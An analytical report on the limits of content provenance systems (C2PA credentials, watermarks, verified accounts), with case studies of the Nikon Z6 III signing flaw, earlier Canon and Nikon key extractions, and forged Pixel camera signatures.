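# Why content provenance breaks down when authentic channels are compromised

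## What signatures, watermarks and verified accounts can show

Content provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and what happened to it afterwards. Camera makers, newsrooms, AI companies and social platforms now produce such records in three main forms. Signed metadata is attached to the file and includes a digital signature that makes later changes detectable. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound, usually to mark it as AI-generated. A verified account has a badge that the platform grants after some check of identity, status or payment, and the badge makes its posts seem more credible.

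Signatures, watermarks and verified accounts each give an audience a reason to trust a source, such as a camera, a signing credential, an account or a broadcaster. In this report, such a source is called an authentic channel. A channel is compromised when someone with no right to it controls all or part of it. False material can then reach the audience with valid marks of origin and pass the checks meant to catch forgeries.

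Much of the technical detail concerns C2PA, a standard named after the group that publishes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The coalition started in 2021, according to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group. It is a Linux Foundation project and, according to C2PA (2025), includes more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals. The signed record that the standard attaches to a media file is called a Content Credential, or a manifest among engineers.

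### One signed photograph

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, version 2.2 of the technical specification, uses the example of a photographer taking a picture with a camera that supports C2PA.

The camera first computes a hash of the image, a short number that a fixed procedure, typically SHA-256, derives from the file's bytes. Anyone can repeat the computation and get the same 256 bits, but finding a second file with the same hash should be practically impossible. Changing even one pixel produces a hash that looks unrelated to the first. C2PA calls such a hash a hard binding because it ties the record to the file's exact bytes, except for any parts the signer leaves out as exclusion ranges, which the standard allows.

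Next the camera records statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. C2PA requires two in every manifest, the hard binding and a list of actions such as "created" or "edited". Others, such as the make of the camera, a thumbnail, the place and the time, are optional. For a viewer worried about fakes, the most important assertion is the kind of source. The World Privacy Forum review gives "Digital capture sampled from real life" and "Pure algorithmic media" as examples of these labels. Attaching such a label to a file does not test whether it is true.

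The camera then gathers the hashes of all the assertions into one structure, the claim, and signs it. Signing takes a pair of keys: a private key, which should never leave the signer, and a public key, which anyone may have. Write $H$ for the hash function, $I$ for the image and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for the assertions, one of which contains $H(I)$. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the claim $c$ and the signature $s$ are

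$$c = \big(H(a_1),\dots,H(a_n)\big), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(c),$$

where $sk$ is the private key. Anyone with the matching public key $pk$ can compute $\mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(c,s)$, which should come out true only if a computation with $sk$ produced $s$ from exactly this $c$. A changed pixel changes $H(I)$, so the picture no longer matches the assertion. Somebody who edits the assertion to fit has changed $c$, and the signature fails. The camera embeds the whole package in the JPEG.

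A public key alone does not identify its owner, so a certificate ties it to a named signer. Under the conformance programme that C2PA opened in 2025, a maker submits its product to a conformance and security evaluation, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. The maker may also have to supply live evidence from the device, such as attestation (the device's signed report on its own state). An approved certificate authority then issues the certificate, which includes an assurance level reflecting how much scrutiny the product passed.

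The certificate names a product or a company, and a viewer usually can't learn anything about the photographer from it. C2PA leaves personal identity out of its core standard to protect privacy. *Identity Assertion* (2024), an extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group, lets a credential holder prove control over a digital identity and attach that identity to the file.

Validation comes last. A validator, which may be a website or a component inside a social platform, recomputes the hash of the image, verifies the signature and follows the certificate back to the authority that issued it. It must then look for that authority on the C2PA trust list, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page sets out. The current specification from C2PA has three nested grades for the result:

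- Well-Formed: the manifest obeys the rules of the format.
- Valid: in addition, nobody has modified the manifest since signing, the signature verifies, the certificate was in date, and the validator has not found it revoked.
- Trusted: in addition, the validator accepts the signer's certificate, normally because it leads back to an authority on the trust list.

Revocation, the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires, is less reliable in practice than it looks. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) reports that some conforming validators still accept credentials already known to be compromised.

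### What a valid signature proves

If the photograph comes back as Trusted and its hash matches, that is strong evidence that the signed bytes have not changed since signing and that the private key behind the certificate produced the signature. The C2PA FAQs also say that faking a Content Credential would require breaking current cryptographic standards. This is true of forging a signature without the key, but it is easier to get a real key to sign something false, which doesn't require breaking any cryptography.

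A signature does not show who caused the key to be used or whether the scene was real. C2PA's diagram of its trust model covers only the signer's identity and places the consumer, who decides whether the assertions are true, outside the model. In the explainer published alongside its specification, the coalition accepts that a record of origin can help establish a file's history but cannot by itself show that what the file depicts is true.

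*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how a manifest that labels an image as human-made can pass every cryptographic check even though an AI model generated the image. According to Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a valid manifest can support a chain of custody, the record of who has handled a file, without establishing that the event in the picture happened.

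A valid signature shows that a particular key signed the file. Concluding that a particular camera captured the image requires several further assumptions: that the key stayed secret, that only the intended program used it, that the program received the image only from the sensor, that the certificate authority correctly identified the party it dealt with, and that the trust list is up to date.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) find in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that most platforms can stop a thief from copying a signing key out of the machine but offer very limited protection against an unauthorised program that uses the key in place. On a PC, the owner normally has administrator rights and can replace or modify any program, including the one that assembles the manifest. Phones are more secure because Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed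 the system's restrictions and can isolate the signing program from other apps. Signing services in data centres are the most secure, largely because their administrators want them to work properly.

Two photographs can therefore carry equally valid signatures but deserve quite different degrees of confidence. Under C2PA, the certificate records this difference as an assurance level, but Young and colleagues noted that, as of January 2026, there was still no guidance on how that level should affect what viewers see.

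### Watermarks

A watermark consists of slight changes to the picture or sound, with no attached record to inspect. Finding these changes requires a detector.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermarking system that Google DeepMind has used on more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder, takes a finished image and adds a payload, a string of bits that can distinguish one AI model or customer from another. The marked image should look the same to a person. A second network, the decoder, scores any image, and the software reports a watermark when the score passes a threshold. The variant that Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels. The operator's control over the mark depends on keeping the trained networks and any associated keys secret, or at least limiting outsiders' access to them.

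How much a positive result shows depends on the threshold $\kappa$. With a lower threshold, the decoder catches more marked images but also raises more false alarms. For their benchmark on 10,000 photographs, Gowal and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked images would trigger it. The partner variant still detected 99.98% of the marked images after random everyday changes such as cropping, compression and colour filters. But at this setting, a decoder that checked a billion unmarked pictures would flag about a million of them.

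The error rate also covers only pictures that nobody has prepared to fool the decoder, so it puts no bound on what an adversary can achieve. Gowal and colleagues list forging the mark and extracting the secret among the threats. They call perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker who can query a public detector without limit may learn from the results, so they want safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, in place before an operator opens a detector to the public.

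A positive detection shows that the image contains the pattern the encoder produces, with a known error rate under ordinary conditions. Relying on it means assuming that only authorized people can run the encoder and that nobody else has learned to imitate its output. Because the mark usually means "an AI made this", a false one discredits a real photograph, whereas a false camera signature makes a fake look real. Young and colleagues use the term reversal attack for attempts to make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real.

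A watermark can also point to a Content Credential stored elsewhere, in case the copy in the file gets lost. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint (a looser kind of hash that survives small edits and so allows a database search). Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them either the file carried a valid manifest or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. In both cases, the confidence comes from the signature and the exact hash. Adding a watermark therefore makes the credential harder to lose, but a layered system still relies on the assumption that the right party used the signing key.

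### Verified accounts

When a platform verifies an account, it vouches for the account but not for the individual files posted there. The check may involve an identity document, evidence that an organisation is what it claims to be, or little more than a payment. The platform then shows a badge beside the account's name.

After a platform verifies an account, what appears under the badge depends on who has access. Anyone who has the password and can pass any second check can post, as can a colleague with publishing rights or anyone holding a phone that is still logged in. Because people lose phones and forget passwords, platforms also let a supposed owner back in without the usual proof, for example through an email address, a telephone number or a support desk. Anyone who gets in this way has the same control as someone who logs in normally. The account's security may therefore depend partly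 on companies the audience never thinks about, such as the owner's email provider or mobile network.

A post from a verified account proves that somebody with access to the account published it. To read it as a statement by the named person or institution, a reader has to assume that the original check established who the owner was, that this owner still controls the account, and that the recovery process can tell an owner from an impostor. Verification badges and certificates both tie a name to an account or a key on one occasion, and audiences treat the tie as if it held from then on.

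Anyone can check a digitally signed photograph years later, because the signature is attached to the file. An ordinary social media post has no such signature, so checking who made it requires the login records, which the platform holds.

### How false material gets a valid mark

A thief who copies a private key from a camera or a publisher's server can sign any file, anywhere, and the certificate will still bear the victim's name. Young and colleagues consider an AI image that an attacker labels as a camera capture and signs with a certificate stolen from a local device. If someone has reported the theft, a validator with a current list of trusted signers can flag the image. Otherwise, even a rigorous validator may display it as valid. The remedy is to revoke the certificate, but this can also cast doubt on authentic pictures signed with the same key.

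A device can also sign content it should not even if nobody has extracted its key. Another program may gain use of the key, or a fault may let an outside image into the signing process. Someone may also photograph a printed image, in which case every signed assertion is accurate because the camera did capture light from a real scene, even though that scene was only a sheet of paper. Storing the key more securely prevents none of these problems. If the fault lies in the design of a device model, the maker may have to withdraw trust from every unit, including those owned by honest users.

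A post from a hijacked account may include no signed file to examine. The intruder gets in through the login or account recovery process and posts under a verification badge that the platform gave to someone else. The owner has a fair chance of seeing the post, and the platform can delete it and return the account, but neither can reach the people who have already acted on it.

A legitimate publisher can also lie by using its own certificate to sign an invented scene as a photograph. Strictly, this is not a compromise, since nobody has taken control of anything, but the viewer still sees a false picture with a valid credential. The signature does tie the falsehood to an organisation that cannot easily disown it. The publisher could claim that someone stole its key, and the signature would not help to test that claim, because the file would verify identically whether the publisher or a thief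 signed it. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence from outside the file, such as server logs, an examination of the device or other pictures of the same event.

Stripping a photograph's metadata leaves the viewer with no evidence of its origin, whereas a compromised channel supplies false evidence, although discussions of C2PA often conflate the two problems. Young and colleagues accordingly classify removal separately from misattribution. C2PA acknowledges that Content Credentials routinely disappear when social platforms resize and recompress uploads, and anyone can also remove them deliberately without any skill.

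C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and the World Privacy Forum review cautions that the absence of credentials alone can lower trust. Engineers can do a fair amount about stripped credentials, for instance by using a watermark to find a stored copy of the manifest, but this doesn't help if the manifest was already false when someone signed it.

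### A worked example

How strongly a credential suggests that an image is real depends on how often fakes carry one too. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose there are 1,000 real images and 1,000 fakes, that 40% of the real ones carry a valid credential, and that forgers get a valid credential onto a fraction $q$ of the fakes.

| Share of fakes with a valid credential ($q$) | Real images with one | Fakes with one | Chance that an image with one is real |
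|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 400 | 1 | 400 / 401 = 99.75% |
| 10% | 400 | 100 | 400 / 500 = 80% |

In general, by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{credential}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.4}{0.5\times 0.4 + 0.5\times q} = \frac{0.4}{0.4+q}.$$

At 0.1%, one in 401 images with a credential is fake. At 10%, one in five is fake, but the file, the signature and the validator's report look the same in both cases.

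The same calculation shows why stripping belongs in a separate category. If platforms remove the credentials from three quarters of the real images that had them, and 0.1% of fakes still carry one, then 100 real images and one fake have a credential. An image with a credential is still 99% likely to be real, but 900 of the 1,000 real images now lack one, as do 999 fakes. A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence either way.

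What a credential shows also depends on the share of fakes among the images being checked, and Jia and colleagues count the expected prevalence of a claim among the conditions of any verification. Fakes may well be the majority among pictures already in dispute. If they outnumber real images nine to one, an image with a credential is about 98% likely to be real when forgers succeed 0.1% of the time, but only 31% likely when they succeed 10% of the time.

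The least realistic part of the example is that it treats $q$ as an average over all fakes. A forger with one working key will save it for the picture that matters rather than use it on a random sample. For fakes of that sort, $q$ could be close to 1. If real and fake images are again equally common, the formula then gives a probability of 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%, that a picture with the credential is real, so the credential would count as evidence against the picture.

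## Nikon's Z6 III signs a picture it did not take

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6 III, a full-frame mirrorless camera. The update introduced the Nikon Authenticity Service, which made the Z6 III the company's first product to support Content Credentials. Nikon (2025) aimed the service at media organisations and at creators whose work requires a high level of trust, and said it would let users prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera.

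To use the signing function, a photographer registered with Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, and applied for a certificate, which the camera downloaded. An outside vendor issues the certificates, according to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's online manual. With a certificate installed, the camera signed the still photographs it took. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reports that Nikon considered the function technically in beta, though it was active and open to the public.

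### From discovery to suspension

Adam Horshack, a photographer, had been analysing the new function in a thread on the forum of DPReview, a camera review site. He had already found one minor bug. The camera read the GMT start time on its certificate as local time, so in some places it waited hours before it began to sign. On 3 September, posting as snapsy (2025) in *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available*, a thread on another photography forum, he reported that the camera could put its credentials on photographs it had not taken. DPReview ran a front-page article about it the same day.

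The weak point was multiple exposure, a function that blends several frames into one picture. It accepted a frame from outside the camera, and the camera signed the blend as if it had captured the whole picture. Horshack owned two Z6 III bodies and had installed a certificate on only one. He photographed a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack!" on the other body, then used the certified body to produce a signed picture of it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online validator accepted the result, though, as PetaPixel pointed out, the certified camera had captured no meaningful part of it. In his account in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, Horshack warned that the same fault would let the camera sign AI-generated images.

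Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September. By the next day, it had suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service with a short notice that mentioned "an issue" but gave no details (Nikon Rumors, *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*, 5 September 2025).

Two days is fast for a camera company, but the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing until they next connected to Nikon's cloud, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. This limit follows from the design, and Nikon had noted in its manual that a camera that stays offline after a revocation still displays its certificate as valid.

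Later in September, Horshack published a second signed picture, which showed a pug in a pilot's uniform in a jet cockpit. He had generated it with Google's Gemini. His first demonstration had begun as a photograph of a screen, but this one was an exact digital copy of an AI image, made without a lens or sensor. The picture had a purple tint, which Horshack attributed to his unfinished colour conversion, so later forgeries might not have it.

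Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduced the pug image and an email Nikon had just sent to everyone registered for the service. Nikon said it would invalidate every certificate issued between the service's launch and its suspension, and that the credentials on pictures signed with them could no longer be used to prove provenance.

### When the revocation took effect, and whether the service came back

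The sources disagree about when the certificate on Horshack's camera was revoked. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* gives the date as November 2025. However, PetaPixel's second article, which must date from September because it describes the flaw as discovered "earlier this month", reports that his pictures already failed validation when somebody forced the software to check for revocation. The certificate must therefore have been revoked by then.

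The November date also conflicts with *Verifying Provenance* itself. The paper, dated 23 April 2026, reports that an Adobe validator still accepted the picture more than six months after the revocation. Six months from even 1 November would end in May, after the paper's date, but a September revocation fits. The revocation therefore took effect in September 2025, at least for the certificate behind Horshack's pictures. Many validators did not check for revocation by default, so they continued to accept the picture of the pug.

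Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. Almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted that it was still disabled. Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6 III on 14 October 2026. The list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) covers lens support, menu names and several exposure and autofocus faults, but mentions neither C2PA nor the multiple-exposure problem. Nikon could have fixed the flaw without listing it, but more than thirteen months after the launch there was no public sign that it had done so or was about to reopen the service.

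This is a surprisingly long time for a fault that looked easy to repair. Shortly after the discovery, Thom Hogan, who writes about Nikon equipment, argued in *Content Inauthentication* that the fix was "probably pretty simple" and would arrive soon in an emergency update.

### What the camera failed to check

In an ordinary photograph, the image $I$ that the camera hashes and signs comes straight from its own sensor. For a multiple exposure, the camera first combines several frames,

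$$I = B(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n),$$

where $B$ is the blending function and each $x_i$ is one frame. The statement "this camera captured $I$" is true only if every $x_i$ came from the camera's own sensor. The Z6 III did not check this. It computed the hash $H(I)$ correctly, signed it with a genuine key and attached a genuine certificate, and the only thing wrong was where one of the frames had come from.

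A validator receives $I$ and its credential but none of the frames, so even a perfect validator would have accepted the picture. Nobody had stolen the key, and Horshack stressed that he had not compromised the cryptography. The signature still proved that a certified Z6 III had output the file and that nobody had changed it since, but Nikon had promised its customers a good deal more than that.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has an authority that other parties lack, and one of them gets it to use that authority on their behalf. Horshack used the phrase "soft targets" for existing camera features that nobody had hardened against this kind of misuse. Multiple exposure is a creative tool for making images such as double portraits, and the source of the first frame did not matter until Nikon connected the output to a signing key.

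Nikon had thought about part of this problem. According to a footnote in its press release, pictures edited inside the camera get no provenance information. The manual page restricts the record to one tone setting and to still photography, but doesn't mention multiple exposure. The most likely explanation is that Nikon classified multiple exposure as shooting rather than editing because the photographer presses the shutter. But a function that loads an existing picture and changes it is also editing.

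### Which inputs may a signing camera accept?

The bluntest remedy, which Horshack proposed, is for the camera never to sign a multiple exposure. PetaPixel thought this perfectly reasonable, since photographers would lose little. The camera also wouldn't need to determine where any frame came from.

PetaPixel suggested that a camera with Content Credentials switched on should refuse to blend any frame that lacks protection. Hogan's proposal is less restrictive. The camera would still make the picture but leave it unsigned if the starting frame was not already authenticated, so a photographer who only wants the visual effect would lose nothing.

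Both proposals require the camera to validate images. If it accepts only frames it signed itself, this is fairly easy, because it can verify them with its own public key. Accepting frames from any signer on the trust list is harder, because the camera takes on the faults of every other maker's products and can't check for revoked certificates without a network connection. It would also have to read the record, not just confirm that one exists. An AI image can carry an accurate credential stating that a model generated it, and a camera that checked only for a valid signature would accept that image and sign the blend as a photograph.

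Another approach is to sign the composite but describe it accurately. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, a file's record lists edits such as cropping as actions. The record of a blended picture should likewise list the blending, identify each source frame and mark any frame that arrived without a credential. Horshack's first picture would then have been correctly labelled as a combination of one frame from the certified camera and one file of unknown origin. This approach keeps the most information, but it depends on the viewer's software to display it. If a platform reduces the record to a small badge, viewers won't see that one source was unsigned.

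Leaving multiple exposures unsigned seems the better default for a camera sold to newsrooms. News agencies rarely need them and can explain a missing credential on one picture, but a false credential can discredit everyone else's credentials, as Nikon found.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses a different deception, photographing an image on a screen. It offers a check that the camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject. This check would help against a fault like Nikon's only if the camera required it for every frame in a blend. Signing the picture at the sensor, before other camera functions can alter it, is a more thorough remedy.

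heise's *Photo news*, a column from a German technology publisher, is less worried about photographed screens. It argues that a credential is useful because it records who took a picture, when, where and with which device, and that an unknown person's snapshot of a monitor would convince few people anyway. This is a fair point about famous events, where an editor knows who was present. It is weaker for pictures from unknown witnesses, for whom the credential may be most of the evidence an editor has. And the Z6 III's fault was damaging even on heise's view, because the record named a device that had not taken the picture.

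New firmware alone would not have been enough, because owners can keep the old version. PetaPixel hoped Nikon could use its cloud service to disable signing on cameras without the repaired firmware. The heise column called on everyone to stop accepting photos from a Z6 III with firmware 2.00. It also proposed that members of the Content Authenticity Initiative test one another's firmware for such gaps, even if this delayed new products.

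Hogan blamed Nikon's secrecy. He wrote that the company had no reliable group of outside testers and no formal way for people like him or Horshack to report a fault, and that he would have hired Horshack under a confidentiality agreement to attack the repaired firmware. The timing supports him, since one owner found the flaw a week after release using a documented feature. Modest outside testing would probably have caught it before Nikon issued any certificates. A reporting channel might also have given Nikon some time to act before the method became public.

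### What the revocation cost honest photographers

Nikon could not revoke only the forgeries, because they passed verification just as ordinary photographs did. Every certified Z6 III ran the same firmware, so any of them could have signed an image it did not take.

The Z6 III had the fault from the first day of the service, so all the credentials the camera had ever issued were equally doubtful. When a thief steals a key, by contrast, pictures signed before the theft may still deserve trust if someone can show when the camera signed them.

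A photojournalist who had covered an event in the last days of August with credentials switched on therefore had files whose provenance Nikon no longer vouched for. The pictures were just as genuine as before, and the photographer could still offer the raw files, the rest of the sequence or a colleague's shots from the same spot as evidence. But the credential had been meant to make gathering such evidence unnecessary. Nikon couldn't replace the credential afterwards, because a new signature on an old file shows only that somebody had the file at the time of signing.

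Probably few fake photos were signed, because the service ran for little more than a week before Nikon suspended it. heise judged that the damage from fake photos was likely to be minor, since few people used Content Credentials. Losing the function did more harm. Owners who had updated their cameras for it, or chosen the model because of it, still did not have it a year later. In an email, Nikon apologised to them as customers who had been "among the first to explore this new feature".

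Horshack nevertheless told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could to address the flaw quickly and comprehensively. He was surely right about the revocation, because leaving the certificates in force would have kept the credentials valid on any forgeries as well as on the genuine pictures.

### Canon and Nikon in 2010 and 2011

Camera makers had sold proof of authenticity before, with worse results. Canon's Original Data Security system added verification data to each picture so that a separate Canon kit could check it for alterations. News agencies including the Associated Press used it. In November 2010 ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that makes forensic software, announced that it had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign altered images, which then passed Canon's own check. In *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), ElcomSoft's chief executive,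 Vladimir Katalov, asked how, if one company could do this, anyone would know that others hadn't been doing it for years. Computerworld reported that ElcomSoft's analyst, Dmitry Sklyarov, thought the flaws lay in the system's design and that the system could not be repaired.

Five months later, ElcomSoft (2011) announced the same result for Nikon's Image Authentication System. It had extracted the signing key from a Nikon camera and listed nine affected models, from the D200 to the D3X. ElcomSoft sells security expertise and had an interest in publicity, but it published forged pictures that anyone with the makers' software could test.

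| | Canon 2010, Nikon 2011 | Nikon 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | The camera did not keep its signing key secret | The camera did not check where a frame came from |
| What a forger needed | The extracted key, and no camera afterwards | A certified Z6 III for every forgery |
| What a valid signature still proved | That somebody had the key | That a certified Z6 III had output the file |
| The maker's response | Nikon gave no reply, and Canon had fixed nothing after five months, according to ElcomSoft | Suspension within two days, then revocation of every certificate |

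The later system was better in some ways. The key stayed in the camera, and Nikon could revoke the certificate so that validators that checked for revocation would no longer trust it. But in both systems, the official software reported a forged picture as genuine.

Earlier security advice probably would not have prevented the Z6 III failure either. Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, recalled a paper he had co-authored fifteen years before, which proposed a hash chain to limit the harm from a stolen camera key. In a hash chain, each new record includes a hash of the one before it, so a thief who obtains the key later can't easily insert a forgery among the older pictures. But the Z6 III itself would have added the pug image to such a chain, in the right order and with a correct hash.

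## Google's Pixel phones and forged camera signatures

Nikon's camera signed an outside picture because Nikon had not guarded one of the camera's ordinary features. Google took the danger of misuse more seriously. On 10 September 2025, within a week of Nikon's suspension, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) described how the new Pixel 10 phones attach a Content Credential to every JPEG photo from the Pixel Camera app, and how Google protects the signature.

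On 25 August 2026, in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a valid signature from the Pixel camera app. He had not copied the signing key, and the chip protecting it had worked as designed.

### How a Pixel phone gets permission to sign

The phone generates its signing keys inside the Titan M2, a security chip. Programs on the phone can send the chip data to sign, but they can't read the private key. This should stop a thief from copying the key and signing files on another machine, as ElcomSoft had done with keys from Canon and Nikon cameras. The chip is certified as strongly resistant to key extraction under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

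A key is useless to a forger without a certificate that validators accept. Google acts as the certificate authority here, and its server issues a certificate only after it has checked an attestation from the phone. The phone builds up the evidence for this report from the moment it powers on. Lynch and Hanna list what the server can verify:

| What Google's server checks | What the check should keep out |
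|---|---|
| The phone is a genuine physical device | A program on a PC that imitates a phone |
| It started up with an approved version of Android | A phone whose owner has replaced the operating system |
| Its software has recent security patches | A phone with flaws that attackers already know |
| The registered camera app requested the key | Any other program that wants to sign as the camera |
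| The secure chip created the key | A key that somebody may have copied |

Each key signs exactly one picture, a choice Google made to protect privacy. Two photos signed with the same key would show that they came from the same phone, and someone could then connect an anonymous post to one under the owner's real name. For the same reason, Google doesn't require a user account when it issues a certificate and doesn't log IP addresses.

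C2PA's conformance programme grades this kind of protection at two assurance levels. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a level shows how confident people can be that the claims a product signs "reflect its intended behavior". Applicants must explain how their product generates and stores keys and how it resists abuse. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate authority SSL.com, describes Level 1's requirements as more flexible and Level 2's as more rigorous. Pixel Camera reached Level 2 on the Pixel 10, and Google said that Android was the only platform where a mobile app could do so at the time.

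An individual phone may receive a lower level than the maximum for its product, so two copies of the same app can sign at different levels.

### The forged image and video

The Content Authenticity Initiative's public validator accepted Buchanan's image as an unedited photograph from Pixel Camera. He also uploaded a video to YouTube, where the description box falsely labeled it "Captured with a camera".

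Buchanan had first signed his files with the help of a physical attack on a phone's hardware. By the time he published, other people had released an easier method, software that took control of fully patched Pixel phones through a flaw in Android. Buchanan had tried it on the Pixel 8a and 9a. He wrote that he had reported the problems to the relevant parties at least 90 days before publishing.

The 8a and 9a are older than the Pixel 10, the phone for which Google had announced Level 2, so success on those two models does not by itself show that a Pixel 10 would have signed the same files. But his explanation of the failure applies to any phone that signs this way once an intruder controls its operating system.

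Google had a part in almost every stage. It made the phone, the operating system and the app, issued the certificate, owns YouTube, and sits on C2PA's steering committee. YouTube's help text, as quoted by a commenter on the forum Hacker News, attributes the metadata behind the label to "a third party (for example, a camera manufacturer)", which in this case was Google itself. The text also warns that somebody might film a screen, but this forgery didn't require filming anything.

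### Why protecting the key did not help

The secure chip receives a claim $c$ and returns the signature $\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(c)$. It has no access to the scene being photographed, so it cannot check whether the claim is true. Its signatures are reliable only if Android restricts use of the key to the right program and that program describes the picture accurately.

Android normally keeps programs apart, so a game or a messaging app can't use the camera app's key. But someone who controls the operating system can pose as the camera app and have the chip sign whatever they like, even though the key never leaves the chip. Buchanan notes that the same access would let an intruder decrypt the owner's Signal messages, so this is a general limit of keys in secure chips.

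Attestation is supposed to catch a phone in this condition, but it checks how the phone started up. An owner who wants full control of an Android phone usually goes through an official unlocking procedure, which erases the phone's data. From then on, the attestation shows the phone as unlocked, and Google refuses to certify its signing keys. An exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw, need not leave any such trace. The intruder takes over while the phone is running, so the attestation still correctly shows Google that the phone started normally with Google's own software and the latest patches.

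Buchanan's forgeries are an exception to Young and colleagues' finding that phones are safer than PCs for signing. A hobbyist who unlocks a phone by the official route loses the ability to sign photos, but a forger who breaks in can keep it. The chip is then a confused deputy, like the Z6 III, although the forger has to do more work than Horshack did.

A forger who misuses a camera's key without stealing it still needs the camera. This is a real restriction if the camera has one long-lived key, because the forgeries stop when somebody repairs or confiscates the camera. It matters less on a Pixel, which uses a new key for each photo. A thief who copied one of these keys would have a key meant for a single photo, but a person in control of the phone can obtain a new key and certificate for every forgery until Google's server stops accepting the phone, so revoking the certificate on one forged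 picture doesn't prevent the next.

### Can Google repair it?

Buchanan concluded that C2PA on Android is broken "in a way that cannot be realistically patched". The public evidence mostly supports him on Pixel phones that people already own, but he goes too far in applying this conclusion to Android as a whole.

When Google patches a software flaw, attestation lets its server refuse certificates to phones that lack the patch. A-SIT Plus, an Austrian IT security company, recommends requiring a minimum patch level, and says that accepting only hardware-backed reports filters out "cheap, commoditised attacks". Lynch and Hanna acknowledged in 2025 that any signed claim depends on an up-to-date app and operating system. In August 2026, however, a cheap, ready-made attack worked even on phones with every available patch, so the server had no newer version to require.

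New flaws now appear faster than Google can ship fixes, according to Buchanan, partly because language models help people find them. Events in the following weeks are at least consistent with this:

- One part of Android's general update for September 2026 fixed 85 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and in other components, as SecurityWeek (2026) reported.
- Kaspersky's *110 vulnerabilities fixed in Google Pixel devices* (2026) covers Google's separate fixes for its own phones that month.
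- Attackers had already used one Pixel flaw, in the cellular modem, before Google fixed it. The attacks were apparently limited and targeted, according to Olivier (2026), in *Pixel : Google bouche une faille critique déjà exploitée*.
- In October, three teams remotely hacked a fully patched Pixel 10 at Pwn2Own Ireland, a contest for security researchers, as Jungco (2026), in *Pixel 10 Hacked 3 Times at Pwn2Own Ireland Despite Patches*, reported.

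None of these is a forged photograph, and a long list of fixes can be a sign of diligence. But it would be rash to assume that Pixel phones will go long without an exploitable flaw.

A forger may need only a few days with an unpatched phone. A patch stops new forgeries from phones that install it, but pictures a compromised phone has already signed keep their valid signatures.

Hardware weaknesses are harder to fix because an update can't replace the chips in a phone that someone has already bought. Buchanan reported that his physical attack still worked on Pixels. But an update can sometimes block at least one way of exploiting a hardware weakness. His attack also worked on an inexpensive Samsung phone until a security update turned on one of Samsung's own protections.

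He was not much encouraged by this, and answered his own question about mitigation with "In theory yes, in practice not really." He may be right that other physical methods would get around Samsung's protection. The protection also wouldn't remove the software flaws that Samsung, like other makers, has to fix. But if one maker could block the attack with an update, Google might be able to as well.

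Google could also refuse to certify phone models with a known hardware weakness, or give them only a Level 1 certificate. The second option would take less away from owners, but it would help only if viewers could tell a Level 1 certificate from a higher one.

A more ambitious fix would prevent the operating system from accessing the picture itself until it has been signed. Lynch and Hanna wrote that Google was working with C2PA on future assurance levels with protections "even deeper into hardware". In September 2026, Apple announced signing at the moment of capture, which Gregory (2026) describes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*.

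Google's Android Protected Confirmation was supposed to guarantee that a user had approved a transaction, even if an intruder controlled Android. *Attacking and Fixing the Android Protected Confirmation Protocol* (2025) found two attacks that let such an intruder issue transactions without the user's consent. Making a photograph is more complicated than approving a transaction, because a modern phone merges and processes several exposures before it has a picture to sign. Either all of that processing would have to move into the protected part of the phone, or the signature would have to cover the unprocessed data.

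### Who could forge a Pixel photo

Most phone security protects the owner from strangers, but a camera signature has to withstand attacks by the owner, who can buy a phone for the purpose, keep it for months and help carry out the attack.

| Way of taking control | Who could use it | Cost | Would an update stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public exploit for a flaw without a patch | Anyone with a suitable phone | Little more than the phone | Yes, once Google ships the patch and requires it |
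| A private exploit | Governments, phone forensics companies and others with moderate funds | Probably high, but the holder can use it repeatedly | Only after somebody else finds the flaw |
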